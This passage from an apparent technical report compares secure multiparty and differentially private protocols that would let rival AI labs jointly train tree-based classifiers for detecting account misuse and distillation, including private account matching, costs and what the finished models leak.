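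The duplication lets the parties multiply two shared numbers efficiently, without a helper to hand out random numbers. The product is the sum of nine smaller products, each of a piece of one number and a piece of the other, and for each of the nine, some party holds both pieces. Training then takes five steps.

1. Each lab splits every entry in its table, including the labels, and distributes the pieces. The three parties now hold the joint table in shares.
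2. For each feature, the parties work out the order of the accounts and keep that order in shares.
3. They calculate a score for every possible threshold.
4. They find the highest score and keep the winning feature and threshold in shares.
5. They test every account against the threshold of its own node, store the results as secret bits, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next layer.

Each leaf gets the most common label among its accounts. The parties can send their shares of the tree to someone entitled to read it, or keep the shares and use them to score new accounts in secret.

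The sorting in step 2 works on one binary digit at a time, starting with the last. Suppose accounts P, Q, R and S have the digits 0, 1, 0 and 1. Accounts with a 0 go first, in their existing order, so P takes place 1 and R takes place 2. Accounts with a 1 follow, so Q takes place 3 and S takes place 4. Each account's place is a running total of 0s or 1s, which the parties can add up from their own pieces. Choosing the right total takes one multiplication per account. The parties then have to rearrange the accounts without learning which account moved where. For 32-bit numbers, they repeat this process 32 times.

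Ents trains a single tree and scores a split by counts instead of gradients. It squares the numbers of innocent and abusive accounts on each side, adds the two squares and divides by the size of that side. In the earlier example, the split on speed scores

(880² + 20²)/900 + (20² + 80²)/100 ≈ 928.9

while a split on odd and even account numbers scores only 820. To find the highest score, the parties compare two scores x and y and get a secret bit c, which is 1 if x is larger. They keep cx + (1 − c)y as the winner without knowing which one it is, and carry its threshold along in the same way. Winners then meet winners, as in a knockout tournament.

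Step 5 contains the main improvement over earlier protocols. The top node is numbered 0, and an account in node j moves to node 2j + 1 if its secret bit is 0 or to node 2j + 2 if the bit is 1. Suppose accounts P, Q, R and S are in order of age and only Q and S are fast, which gives them a bit of 1. Sorting by the secret bit gives P, R, Q, S. Sorting by this one extra bit prepares the data for the next layer, because it groups the slow accounts before the fast ones and keeps each group in order of age.

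An earlier protocol by Hamada and colleagues sorts all the data again for each layer of the tree. One by Abspoel and colleagues sorts only once, but gives every node a table as long as the full dataset. Lin and colleagues wrote or adapted code for both and compared them with Ents on 245,057 records of skin colours with four features. Training a tree with six layers of tests on a local network took 1,784 seconds with Ents, 6,271 with Hamada's protocol and 18,602 with Abspoel's. Ents was almost as accurate as scikit-learn, ordinary software that trains without secrecy. Both classified 98.98 percent of the skin records correctly. On a census dataset, Ents scored 84.94 percent and scikit-learn 85.26 percent, mainly because they broke ties between equally good splits differently.

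### Why comparing, dividing and hiding paths cost so much

Each party can add secret numbers by adding its own pieces, but comparing them is harder. To compare 36 and 42, using the pieces from the first section, the parties subtract piece by piece and get 57, 68 and 69, which add up to 194 and count as 94. If numbers from 50 to 99 stand for negative ones, 94 means −6, so 42 is larger. But nobody may see the 94, so the parties have to work out in secret whether the result is between 50 and 99, and that depends on every carry from the lower digits.

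In *Privacy-Preserving Training of Tree Ensembles over Continuous Data* (2021), Adams, Choudhary and colleagues describe a comparison that takes six rounds of messages and 84 bits in the number format they used. If a message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, one comparison takes at least 0.12 seconds. A million independent comparisons can share the same six rounds, but choosing the best of 1,000 splits takes ten successive batches of comparisons, or more than a second of waiting.

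Division has no simple formula for secret shares, so the parties approximate the answer by repeated multiplication. To find 1/26, one common method starts with a guess x and replaces it with x(2 − 26x). From 0.03, this gives 0.0366, then 0.0384, then 0.03846, which is correct to four digits. Each step needs the result of the one before. Squares and quotients also take more digits than the numbers they are computed from, so Ents uses 32-bit numbers for most of the computation and switches to 128 bits only for the scores.

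In microbenchmarks by Lu and colleagues on a local network, a million multiplications took 1.4 seconds and a million comparisons took 2.2. At the rates measured in smaller tests, a million divisions would take 38 seconds and a million evaluations of the logistic function would take 42. Boosting evaluates the logistic function for every account after every tree.

Hiding each account's path through the tree adds more computation. Ordinary training processes only the accounts that reach a given node. If servers did the same on secret shares, they would learn how many accounts reached the node and which rows they were in. Most protocols therefore process the whole table at every node and mark the accounts that belong there with secret lists of 1s and 0s, like those in MP-FedXGB. In a tree with six layers and 63 tests, each account then goes through 63 calculations per feature instead of six.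 Ents reduces this to six by secretly keeping each node's accounts next to one another.

The parties can't stop growing a branch early, even if all its accounts have the same label, because stopping would reveal that the labels match. Adams and colleagues grow every branch to full depth with dummy nodes and use a secret bit to mark the node whose answer counts.

Squirrel, a protocol for two parties with vertical data, keeps track of paths with less work. Each party has its own list of 0s and 1s for every node, and a person belongs to the node only if both lists have a 1 for that person. Suppose the best split for labs A and B is on the number of networks a person's code scans, which only lab B holds. For each child node, lab B changes its list to 0 for everyone on the other side of the threshold, and lab A keeps its list from the parent node. Neither lab can see the other's list, so neither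 knows exactly who is in a node once both have made a split above it.

### Binning, random splits and approximations

Sorting is necessary only if every value in the data is a possible threshold. With 32 bins per feature, a node has 31 candidate splits per feature, regardless of the number of accounts. In vertical training, each lab can bin its own features in plaintext. In horizontal training, no lab knows the full range of a feature, so Adams and colleagues compute the minimum and maximum in secret and divide the range into bins of equal width. For values from 0 to 150 and six bins, the boundaries are 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125.

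Equal-width bins work badly when a few values are extreme, as they often are in account data. If one account sent 30,000 requests per minute, the first of 32 bins would run from 0 to about 940, and the tree could not split at the useful threshold of 30. Adams and colleagues saw a similar loss on a dataset about back pain, where a single tree's accuracy fell from 79 to 70 percent. Ordinary software did no better with the same bins, so the loss came from the binning and not the encryption. Labs could avoid most of the problem by agreeing on bin boundaries in advance or by replacing counts with their logarithms.

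*XORBoost*, a protocol by Deforth, Desgroseilliers and colleagues (2022), uses extra computation to sort each feature once in secret, which gives better bins. It then trains boosted trees on the resulting histograms. It stores the chosen feature as a secret list of 0s with a single 1, so that multiplying the table by this list selects that feature's column without revealing which one it is.

Another way to avoid sorting is to choose thresholds at random. In extra-trees, each tree gets a random selection of features and a random threshold for each, and training decides only which of these tests to use at each point in the tree. The trees vote instead of correcting one another's errors, and many mediocre trees can be accurate together. On the back pain data, Adams and colleagues got 81.3 percent accuracy this way, close to the 83.4 percent of the ordinary version. Extreme values cause the same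 problem for random thresholds as for equal bins, since a random number between 0 and 30,000 is rarely near 30.

The remaining shortcuts replace expensive functions with cheaper ones. Squirrel approximates the middle of the logistic curve with a sum of sine waves, which suit secret shares because

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

If x and y are the two parties' shares of a score, each party calculates the sine and cosine of its own share, and two secret multiplications combine these into the sine of the full score. Secret shares wrap around when they get too large, but this doesn't affect the result because the sine wave repeats too. The resulting probability is off by at most about 2.2 percentage points. Squirrel also replaces SecureBoost's Paillier encryption with a newer kind that packs thousands of gradients into one ciphertext. Converting a million shared gradients to encrypted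 form took 0.5 seconds, compared with about 2,000 seconds for Paillier with a 1024-bit key.

*Guard-GBDT*, by Song, Cui and colleagues (2025), uses rougher approximations. It divides the range from −5 to 5 into 12 segments and rounds every leaf number down to the start of its segment, so the parties don't have to perform a division. To place the leaf for fast accounts, where −G = 30 and H = 25, they only need to check that 30 lies between 0.83 × 25 and 1.67 × 25. The leaf number becomes 0.83 instead of 1.15, which lowers the probability of abuse from 76 percent to 70. For slow accounts, the probability falls from 13 percent to 7.6. Later trees can correct these errors. Guard-GBDT also sends 18 bits per masked gradient instead of 64, since the other bits carry no information.

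Its formula for choosing splits is more doubtful. Song and colleagues replace the gain with

(H_R + λ)G_L² + (H_L + λ)G_R²

and make the result negative if the left side has at least half of H. They say that this always picks the same split as the real gain, but it doesn't in the example with 1,000 accounts. With slow accounts on the left, the split on speed scores about −5.0 million. A split unrelated to abuse, with 490 accounts on the left and the usual 10 percent of them abusive, scores about +10.1 million and would win.

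Guard-GBDT's published accuracy is still close to that of ordinary XGBoost. With five trees of depth 4, it classified 89.4 percent of a phishing dataset correctly, compared with 89.9 percent for XGBoost. The software may use a different formula from the printed one, or the printed formula may work well enough on the test data. Labs could avoid the risk by comparing two gains exactly, multiplying out the denominators instead of dividing. Song and colleagues reject this because it takes eight multiplications per comparison, but by Squirrel's timings, eight multiplications take less than a third as long as one division.

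### Published costs

All five protocols assume semi-honest parties. The papers define depth differently, so the table gives the number of tests in each tree. A depth-5 tree in Squirrel has 15 tests, as does a depth-4 tree in XORBoost or Guard-GBDT.

| Protocol | Parties | Records × features | Tests per tree | Time per tree | Protection fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XORBoost | 2 and a dealer | 25,000 × 300 | 15 | Under 90 s | The dealer colludes with a party |
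| Squirrel | 2 | 1,000,000 × 20 | 15 | 94 s local, 172 s wide-area | – |
| Ents | 3 | 245,057 × 4 | 63 | 1,784 s local, 8,737 s wide-area | Any two parties collude |
| Guard-GBDT | 2 and a dealer | 50,000 × 10 | 15 | 35 s local, 393 s wide-area | The dealer colludes with a party |
| Adams, extra-trees | 2 and a dealer | 14,552 × 140 | 1 | 2.2 s local | The two parties collude, or the dealer colludes with one |

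The dealer, a third party, produces the random numbers for multiplications and comparisons before training begins. The times for XORBoost, Ents and extra-trees leave out this preparation, which can be a serious omission. Lu and colleagues say that preparation for Pivot, an older protocol without a dealer, can take hundreds of times as long as the training.

The wide-area networks also differ. Squirrel used one with a bandwidth of 200 megabits per second and a round trip of 20 milliseconds. Guard-GBDT and Ents both used round trips of 40 milliseconds, with bandwidths of 100 and 40 megabits per second respectively. The round trip can matter more than the bandwidth. With 10,000 records, Guard-GBDT exchanged 21.5 megabytes per tree, which takes about two seconds at 100 megabits per second. But training took 289 seconds on the wide-area network and 20 seconds on the local one, so the parties spent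 most of the time waiting for each other's messages.

Squirrel looks faster than the newer Guard-GBDT. It trained a tree on 100,000 records with 20 features in 12 seconds on a local network, while Guard-GBDT took 35 seconds for half as many records and features. Different machines and programming languages may explain part of the gap. Song and colleagues, who developed Guard-GBDT, didn't test Squirrel because they thought two other systems had already outperformed it. One of those systems is HEP-XGB, but Lu and colleagues, who developed Squirrel, report that Squirrel is three to four times faster than HEP-XGB.

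Ents is the slowest mainly because it hides more. Squirrel and Guard-GBDT let each party bin its own features and see the thresholds for those features, whereas Ents computes everything on secret shares and considers every feature value as a possible threshold.

### What a million accounts would cost

Suppose the labs want 100 trees with 15 tests each, trained on a million accounts with 50 features. The estimates below assume the hardware and networks used in the original experiments and scale the published times as follows.

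- For histograms with announced splits, Squirrel's timings for single operations supply the cost of 1,550 candidate splits per node, with an allowance for waiting and for a third party.
- For Squirrel, the time rises with the number of features as it did in a test on 100,000 records, by a factor of 1.8 on a local network and 1.3 on a wide-area one.
- For XORBoost, the time rises with the number of table entries and with the length of the secret rearrangements, which dominate the work.
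- For Ents, the time rises with the number of entries and the logarithm of the number of accounts, and falls by up to a third because the trees have four layers instead of six.

| Method | Who learns the splits | One tree | 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histograms, splits announced | Every lab | 10 to 30 seconds | Under an hour |
| Squirrel, vertical data | The owner of the feature | 3 to 4 minutes | 5 to 6 hours |
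| XORBoost | Nobody | 13 minutes | 22 hours, plus preparation |
| Ents, local network | Nobody | 19 to 28 hours | About 3 to 4 months |
| Ents, wide-area network | Nobody | 4 to 6 days | Over a year |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the first row is the least certain because none of the five papers tested that design. Training 100 trees with Ents would take somewhat less time than the table suggests, since later trees could reuse the first sorting. Lin and colleagues planned to add boosting but had not yet done so.

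Labs can also rent faster networks and larger servers, so even the longer times could shrink considerably. Using fewer records would be cheaper. Abuse is rare, so the labs could keep every abusive account, draw a random tenth of the innocent ones and adjust the probabilities afterwards. That would cut the computation almost tenfold. Speed matters because abusers such as MiniMax can change their behaviour within a day, so a classifier that takes weeks to retrain would often be out of date.

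### What stays public

None of the protocols hides the size of the problem. The parties know the number of records and features, the number and maximum depth of the trees, and settings such as the number of bins. With horizontal data, each lab sends shares of every record, so the others can count that lab's records. A lab could disguise its size by adding dummy accounts with secret gradients and Hessians of zero. These wouldn't change the sums, but the extra rows would increase training time for everyone. Announcing the splits avoids leaking the record count, since each lab then shares only a histogram of fixed size.

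Besides the size of the data, XORBoost reveals only the number of trees and their depth. Squirrel and Guard-GBDT also reveal which party owns the test at each node, and the owner learns the test's feature and threshold. If the test is at the top of the first tree, the owner can use its threshold to guess labels, as lab B did in the last section. A proof of security doesn't rule this out, because it counts the threshold as part of the owner's output. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may exploit the splits and leave the problem to separate work.

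What the finished model reveals to those who read or query it is a further question, and a later section takes it up.

### Who would run the servers

The labs can leave the computing to other organisations. Adams and colleagues and Deforth and colleagues both describe arrangements in which any number of data owners send shares to a few servers that such organisations run. The protection then depends on who runs the servers, because two operators can collude without visibly breaking the protocol, by comparing their shares on a separate machine.

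If labs A, B and C ran Ents, any two of them could recover every record of the third. An intruder who broke into two of the servers could do the same, as could a court able to order both operators to hand over their data. Ents therefore exposes more than NVFlare's encrypted mode, where two colluding labs learn the third lab's sums but never hold shares of its raw records. XORBoost suits rivals better because it protects a lab's data even if all the other computing parties collude, provided the dealer stays honest.

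The dealer never receives any data, but the labs must trust it not to collude with any of them. It knows the random number a in every masked value x − a that the parties reveal to one another, so if one party passed it x − a, the two of them could calculate x. The labs could instead generate the random numbers jointly, which Deforth and colleagues describe as slower but more secure. For two labs with vertical data, Squirrel needs no dealer or other outsider.

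Large cloud companies have the machines and staff to run the servers, but they aren't neutral. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. All three also develop their own models. Even a lab that runs its own server often rents it from one of these companies. If two labs rent from the same company, that company could in principle read both servers' memory, so the two servers would in practice count as one party. The published tests are adequate for measuring speed, but they involved no rivals, so they provide little evidence about such arrangements. Lin and colleagues ran all three parties on one machine, and Adams and colleagues used separate machines in Microsoft's cloud.

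Trusted execution environments would reduce the cloud company's access, but the labs would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The labs could also choose operators with little in common, such as an audit firm, a university and a government institute in different countries. These operators would have less reason to collude, but the labs would need to pay them and check that they keep their servers separate.

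The Frontier Model Forum could also take part, but its members are the companies whose data it would handle, so it would fit better as the dealer than as a computing party. As the dealer it would store no customer data, and the labs could require it to delete its random numbers after each run. A member that wanted to misuse the system would then need the Forum's help before or during the run, because the Forum couldn't help afterwards.

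## Matching accounts without revealing customers

Vertical training can't start until the labs know which of their records concern the same person. SecureBoost begins with a matching protocol, and Lu and colleagues designed Squirrel for two tables that such a protocol has already matched. The usual protocol is private set intersection (PSI), which finds the records two parties have in common without revealing the rest, but between rival labs even the list of shared customers is sensitive.

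### How PSI finds shared customers

Comparing hashes, which are scrambled versions of customers' email addresses or phone numbers, could reveal those customers to a rival lab. A hash function scrambles a given phone number the same way for everyone, so a lab could hash every possible number and look up its rival's hashes in the results. Private set intersection (PSI) prevents this by giving each lab a secret key.

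In one common method, each lab turns its customer identifiers into numbers and raises them to a secret exponent. In a toy version, lab A has customers 2, 3 and 9 and the secret exponent 3. Lab B has customers 3, 6 and 13 and the secret exponent 5. Both labs keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 23.

1. Lab A cubes its numbers and sends 8, 4 and 16.
2. Lab B raises these to the fifth power and returns 16, 12 and 6.
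3. Lab B raises its own numbers to the fifth power and sends 13, 2 and 4.
4. Lab A cubes these and gets 12, 8 and 18.

The order of the exponents makes no difference, so customer 3 has become 12 on both lists. Lab A recognises 12 as its own second customer and tells lab B that the first number on B's list matched. Lab A can't tell who 8 and 18 are without lab B's exponent. A real version uses a prime with hundreds of digits instead of 23, so that nobody can find the exponent by trying every possibility.

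Both labs now know that customer 3 uses both services. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* that banks and hospitals are often not allowed to disclose even that they share a customer or patient. For labs, the problem is mainly commercial. Lab A would learn which of its business customers also pay lab B, and its sales staff could offer them a discount to leave lab B. A dishonest lab could also add a list of sales prospects to its input to find out which of them use the rival's service. The labs would disclose less if they matched only customers they had banned, but a classifier also needs examples of innocent customers.

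Sun and colleagues' solution is to train on everyone who uses at least one of the services. Their protocol gives each person an encrypted identifier, and neither lab can tell which of its customers the other lab also has. It still reveals how many customers each lab has and how many they share. Each lab has to invent data for people who aren't its customers. The passive party copies the features of a random real customer, and the active party labels the person negative. In misuse detection, that would mark every abuser known only to lab B as innocent. Sun and colleagues also designed the method for neural networks, not trees.

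### Keeping the match secret

Circuit-PSI goes further by keeping the match itself in secret shares, so neither party learns who is in the intersection. The two can still compute on it, as *Private Data Imputation* (2025) explains.

If each lab had a million customers, comparing every customer of lab A with every customer of lab B would take a trillion comparisons. To avoid this, the labs use three public hash functions to assign each customer up to three numbered buckets. Lab A uses a method called cuckoo hashing to put each of its customers in only one of their assigned buckets, moving customers between their buckets until none holds more than one person. Lab B puts each of its customers in all of their assigned buckets. If the labs share a customer, lab B's copy will therefore be in the bucket that lab A chose.

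For each bucket, lab B picks a random number and sets up a function that returns this number for any of lab B's customers in the bucket and an unrelated number for anyone else. Lab A applies the function to its customer without showing lab B who that is. Lab A can't tell which kind of number it got, because both look random. The labs then compare lab A's result with lab B's number without revealing either one, and each lab gets a secret share of a bit that is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

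Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present AnonGBDT in *Practical Anonymous Two-Party Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* and describe it as the first protocol to train boosted trees on such hidden matches. It multiplies each person's gradient by the secret bit, so people without a match add nothing to the sums. Neither lab learns who matched or how many did.

### Why the matching runs twice

The uneven hashing causes a problem when the labs build histograms, because the secret gradients are in the order of lab A's buckets. Lab A knows which customer it put in each bucket, so it can add up the right gradients for each bin of its own features. Lab B can't do the same because it doesn't know which customer each gradient belongs to. Its customers 4 and 7 might both be in the second bucket, and only lab A knows that the gradient there belongs to customer 7. Lab A can't share this without revealing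 that customer 7 is on its list.

Huang and colleagues' base design avoids the problem by turning lab B's whole feature table into secret shares in lab A's order. The labs must then make a secret selection for every combination of person, feature and bin. With 100,000 people, 50 features and 16 bins, a single node requires 80 million selections.

The final design runs circuit-PSI a second time with the roles swapped. In this run, lab B chooses one bucket for each of its customers, so it knows the order of the gradients. Each lab builds the histograms for its own features from the run whose order it knows. A sum is the same in any order, so the labs can then compare splits from both sets of histograms.

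This requires the labs to keep two sets of secret gradients and two secret lists of who is in each node, one in each lab's order. Suppose the best split is on one of lab B's features. Lab B knows which customers in its own order go left, but the labs must also update the list in lab A's order. Lab B therefore prepares a masked left-or-right bit for each of its customers, and lab A retrieves the bit for the person in each of its buckets, using the same kind of function as the matching. The mask prevents lab A from reading the bit, so the two labs hold it in shares. One round of retrieval covers all the nodes on a level whose splits belong to the same lab.

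### What hidden matching costs

Huang and colleagues compared their two designs on artificial data, with 50 features per lab and 15 tests per tree. They used a single processor thread and a simulated 200-megabit-per-second wide-area network.

| Records per lab | Time, base design | Time, final design | Traffic, base design | Traffic, final design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,874 s | 195 s | 26.1 GB | 0.6 GB |
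| 250,000 | Out of memory | 347 s | Out of memory | 1.1 GB |
| 1,000,000 | Out of memory | 1,121 s | Out of memory | 4.0 GB |

The final design was up to 20 times faster than the base design and sent up to 44 times less data. The paper doesn't report how many trees the timed runs built, but its timings for single operations are consistent with only one or two.

Squirrel is a more useful comparison, because labs could use it if they were willing to reveal their shared customers. On wide-area networks, AnonGBDT's running time and traffic were at most 1.8 times Squirrel's. For example, with 140,000 records and 23 features, AnonGBDT took 669 seconds to train ten trees over a connection of 100 megabits per second, while Squirrel took 400. On a local network the two were about equally fast. But AnonGBDT includes general improvements, such as a more efficient approximation of the logistic function,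 that would speed up Squirrel too, so hiding the match adds somewhat more overhead than these ratios suggest. If AnonGBDT took 1.8 times as long as Squirrel, it would need 9 to 11 hours to train 100 trees, compared with an estimated 5 to 6 for Squirrel.

### What remains visible

AnonGBDT assumes two semi-honest parties. Adding a third lab would require a new protocol or a separate model for each pair of labs. Each lab learns the length of the other's customer list, unless the other lab adds dummy accounts. As in Squirrel, the lab that owns a split sees it, and both labs know which lab owns each split. Huang and colleagues write that all known secure two-party protocols for training trees reveal the splits, and that hiding them efficiently is an open problem.

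The paper doesn't mention that the finished model's scores can reveal which customers matched. When the labs score a list of customers, the protocol multiplies each score by the secret match bit before revealing it to one lab. A customer without a match therefore gets a score of exactly 0, which corresponds to a 50 percent probability of abuse. A matched customer's score is the sum of many leaf numbers and will almost never be exactly 0. If lab A receives the scores for its whole list, it can tell which of its customers also use lab B.

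The labs could fix this by secretly comparing each score with a threshold and revealing only which customers score above it. A customer without a match would then look like any other customer with a low score. Lab A would still learn that everyone above the threshold also uses lab B, but it would have a better reason to know that.

### Abusers who avoid a match

All these protocols need an identifier that is the same at both labs. In *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked at how often pairs of databases have one. They sampled pairs from 100,000 databases built from Wikidata and kept those related closely enough to be candidates for vertical training. Of these pairs, 0.2 percent matched completely and 3.5 percent matched in part. Another 70.9 percent had columns in common but no identical records, and the rest had no columns in common. These databases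 cover all kinds of subjects, so two labs that both register people by email would find many more matches. But Wu and colleagues also mention a case closer to misuse, in which a bank and a bitcoin company want to detect money laundering together but have nothing to match on because bitcoin wallets are anonymous.

Distillers also try not to be recognised. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic attributed it partly because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. PSI can't make that connection because it only finds identical entries.

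Exact matching would also distort the training data, because honest customers have no reason to hide and would match more often than abusers. Suppose 900 innocent people and 100 abusers use both labs. If half of the innocent people but only 5 percent of the abusers sign up with the same email address at both, the labs will match 450 innocent people and 5 abusers. The classifier would have almost no abuse to learn from, and its few examples would come from the most careless abusers. Nobody has published the real percentages for AI labs.

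Payment details are harder to fake than names, but they don't solve the problem either. Matching by card would flag the reseller in the earlier example, who used each card once at each of three labs, but it would also flag an honest customer who pays for three chatbots with one card. The match becomes useful only when the labs combine it with other evidence, such as all three accounts running at full speed from the first day. Many online companies also leave card numbers to a payment processor, which might then have to take part in the matching. Resellers can avoid the match by using a different card at each lab.

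Device and network identifiers have similar weaknesses. A program that sends requests directly to a model has no browser to recognise, and abusers can change their IP addresses. One address may also serve thousands of people in an office or on a mobile network. The labs would have to match addresses within short periods and treat each address as a group of accounts, but AnonGBDT takes one record per identifier.

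### Approximate matches and their errors

Approximate matching accepts identifiers that are similar but not identical. A common technique breaks names into pairs of adjacent letters. "Annalee" and "Annalea" each have six pairs and share five of them. Each organisation hashes each name's pairs into a short string of 0s and 1s called a Bloom filter, and two records match if their filters are similar enough.

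The choice of cut-off trades false matches against missed ones. In *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data* (2025), raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 increased precision, the share of declared matches that were correct, but reduced recall, the share of true matches found. According to *xDup* (2026), revealing Bloom filters to another party leaves them open to attack. The paper proposes a cryptographic protocol, a form of fuzzy PSI, for finding people who have registered with several aid organisations. The protocol's recall was 99.4 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for an alternative.

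These results come from people whose details vary by accident. A false name needn't resemble the real one, so recall would probably be much lower for abusers. False matches would also be a problem at the scale of a lab. Two lists of a million customers each contain a trillion possible pairs, so even an error rate of one in a billion would produce 1,000 false matches. Some would attach a stranger's behaviour to an innocent person.

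False matches harm training too. Nock, Hardy and colleagues (2018), in *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated Resolution*, suggest focusing on avoiding matches between records with different labels. If lab B's record of a heavy network scanner is matched with an innocent customer's label, the tree learns that scanning is harmless. Confusing two innocent customers does less damage. Using the labels during matching noticeably improved the models in their experiments.

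*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) lists the overheads and assumptions of earlier fuzzy PSI protocols. In some, part of the overhead doubles with each additional attribute compared, so it grows by a factor of 1,024 for ten attributes. Some also require one party's records to be well separated from one another. Accounts that a reseller registers in bulk may be nearly identical, so they could easily violate this condition.

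### When the labs don't need a match

Horizontal training avoids all of this, and the finished model can score an account that exists at only one lab. It is the better choice for catching abusers who use a new identity at each lab but behave similarly, as resellers' accounts seem to. Vertical training is worth the trouble only if the labs can match the same people across both services and those people's behaviour looks harmless at each lab separately.

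The labs could also combine the two approaches by matching payment methods and adding one secret column to a horizontal table. The column might record whether another lab has banned an account that used the same payment method. XORBoost and Ents train on tables split into secret shares, so they could in principle use such a column, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Exact matching would work best between a lab and an aggregator that resells access to its models. Both companies handle every request the aggregator forwards, so they could match records by request number. Neither would learn anything new from the overlap, since both already know which requests were forwarded.

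## What the finished model reveals, and what noise can hide

Hidden matching and secure computation protect the labs' data only until the labs receive the result they agreed on. If that result is a set of trees, each lab can study them indefinitely. Maddock, Cormode and colleagues (2022) point out in *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* that the split decisions in a securely trained tree can directly reveal sensitive information about the training data.

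### What a lab can read in the file

The TimberStrike attack showed that the first tree in a saved XGBoost model can reveal exactly how many accounts each leaf holds and how many of them are abusive. Scikit-learn's random forests, whose trees train independently and then vote, store the number of training records of each class at every node.

*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa et al., 2024) uses these counts to rebuild training data. Suppose a small dataset has two innocent accounts. If one tree shows that both are slow and another shows that exactly one is new, then one account must be slow and new, and the other slow and old. Often the counts fit several possible datasets. If only one of the two accounts is slow and only one is new, for example, the slow account may or may not be the new one. More trees rule out more of the possibilities, and a program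 designed for such puzzles searches for the most likely dataset that fits all the counts.

The attack rebuilt all or nearly all of the data when every tree had trained on the same records, even with few trees. Random forests usually train each tree on a random draw that includes some records twice and leaves others out. The counts then reflect the original data less accurately, but the attack still recovered most of it. A table of a million accounts would be much harder to rebuild, because it contains far more detail than a few thousand counts can determine. The labs can also delete the counts from the file.

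A participating lab can learn more from the model than an outsider can, because it knows its own share of the training data. Suppose no account at lab A shares a payment method with more than five others, but the joint model's first tree has a test for "more than 40". The test is there because it separated real accounts in training, so lab B or lab C must have had accounts above 40. If the leaf for those accounts has the value 1.69 and H = 15, lab A can calculate that it contains 60 accounts, 57 of them abusive, and that all 60 came from its rivals. Lab A has learned that a rival suffered a certain kind of attack, and roughly how large it was. If the group had only two labs, lab A would also know which rival it was.

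### What the scores reveal

Keeping the file away from the labs doesn't prevent this, because lab A could invent an account that shares its card with 41 others and request a score for it. If each of the 50 features has 32 bins, lab A can start from one account and try every other value, changing one feature at a time, with 50 × 31 = 1,550 queries. The results show where the score jumps, which is the first step in model extraction, or copying a model by querying it. Testing combinations of features would take more queries, but a lab that scores a million real accounts could easily hide a few thousand invented ones among them.

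Scores can also reveal facts about a rival's whole dataset. In the earlier example, the joint model eventually scores fast accounts at 80 percent. Lab A knows that 42 of its own 50 fast accounts, or 84 percent, are abusive. If it guesses that it supplied half of all the fast accounts, it can correctly infer that about 76 percent of the other labs' fast accounts are abusive. Nobody appears to have measured how well such inferences work on boosted trees that several owners trained together.

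In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Preen and Smith (2025) measured this in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, using an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains 100 stand-in models on similar data to learn how large the error on a record usually is, then checks whether the real model's error is unusually small.

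They tested about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, including XGBoost. The attack did significantly better than guessing for only 451 combinations at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and for 97 at 0.1 percent. These low counts are weak evidence of safety because four of the six datasets had only 583 to 5,000 records. Even with 5,000 records, 0.1 percent is only five, and with so few cases a working attack would often fail a significance test. A different measure, which compared the records with the highest and lowest membership scores, almost always showed that the attack was better than guessing.

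The risk depended heavily on the model's settings and was higher with deep trees, many trees and small leaves. Simple rules derived from one dataset identified the riskiest fifth of XGBoost settings on the other five datasets with an average accuracy of 94 percent, compared with 80 percent for calling every setting safe. Avoiding the risky settings usually had little effect on the model's performance. In one case, it lowered a random forest's AUC by at most 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. Labs could apply such rules before training, although a misuse classifier needs some small leaves to recognise small groups of abusers.

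Membership inference is probably less useful to rivals than to abusers. Lab A would need lab B's row for a customer to test whether that customer was in lab B's data, but it has only its own row. Abusers know how their accounts behaved at lab B, so with access to the model they could test whether those accounts were in the training data and sometimes find out whether lab B had caught them.

Labs might also want explanations of the classifier's decisions, for instance to handle appeals from banned customers. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes membership inference attacks that use explanations, including explanations that give the smallest change that would have altered the result. In misuse detection, such an explanation might be "below 30 requests per minute, this account would have passed", which reveals the threshold.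 The review also cites an experiment in which membership inference succeeded more often against decision trees than against models that are harder to interpret.

### Random splits and noisy leaves

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one account from either the file or the scores. Training data affects both a tree's tests and its leaf numbers. *S-BDT* (Peinemann, Kirschte and colleagues, 2023) chooses the tests at random, without using the data, so only the leaf numbers need noise. In its version for several data owners, each tree takes four steps.

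1. The labs jointly draw a random feature and a random threshold for every node, in a way that lets each lab check that nobody influenced the draw.
2. Each lab sends its own accounts down the tree and adds up g and h in every leaf. It caps each account's values so that no account can affect the sums too much.
3. Secure aggregation adds the labs' sums, with random noise included.
4. Each lab divides the noisy G by the noisy H plus λ and changes the sign, which gives the leaf number.

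A threshold of 40 would now reveal nothing about lab B, because it was chosen at random. Most random tests are poor, but a few hundred trees usually include enough useful ones. Without any noise, random tests lowered AUC by 0.008 on census income data and by 0.004 on spam detection.

The noise has to be large enough to hide one account, and its size doesn't depend on how many accounts there are. Suppose the labs train 100 trees, cap g at 0.5 and h at 0.25, and treat the two sums equally. S-BDT's formulas then give noise of about 36 in G and 18 in H for a total ε of 1. In the example with 1,000 accounts, the fast accounts have G = −30 and H = 25, so the noise would make their leaf number useless. With a million accounts in the same proportions, G is −30,000 and H is 25,000, so the noise changes the leaf number by only about 0.1 percent. At ε = 0.1, the noise is nine times as large, but still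 small compared with the sums for a million accounts. This helps to explain why noise ruined the small models in Di Gennaro and colleagues' test.

If the labs generate the noise themselves, each lab can subtract its own part. If three labs each contribute a third of the required variance (the square of the noise's typical size), the noise left after lab A subtracts its part is too small for the promised ε. Each lab would have to contribute half the required variance to protect itself against one curious rival, and all of it to protect itself against two that cooperate. Protecting against two makes the typical size of the total noise about 1.7 times what a trusted outsider would need to add.

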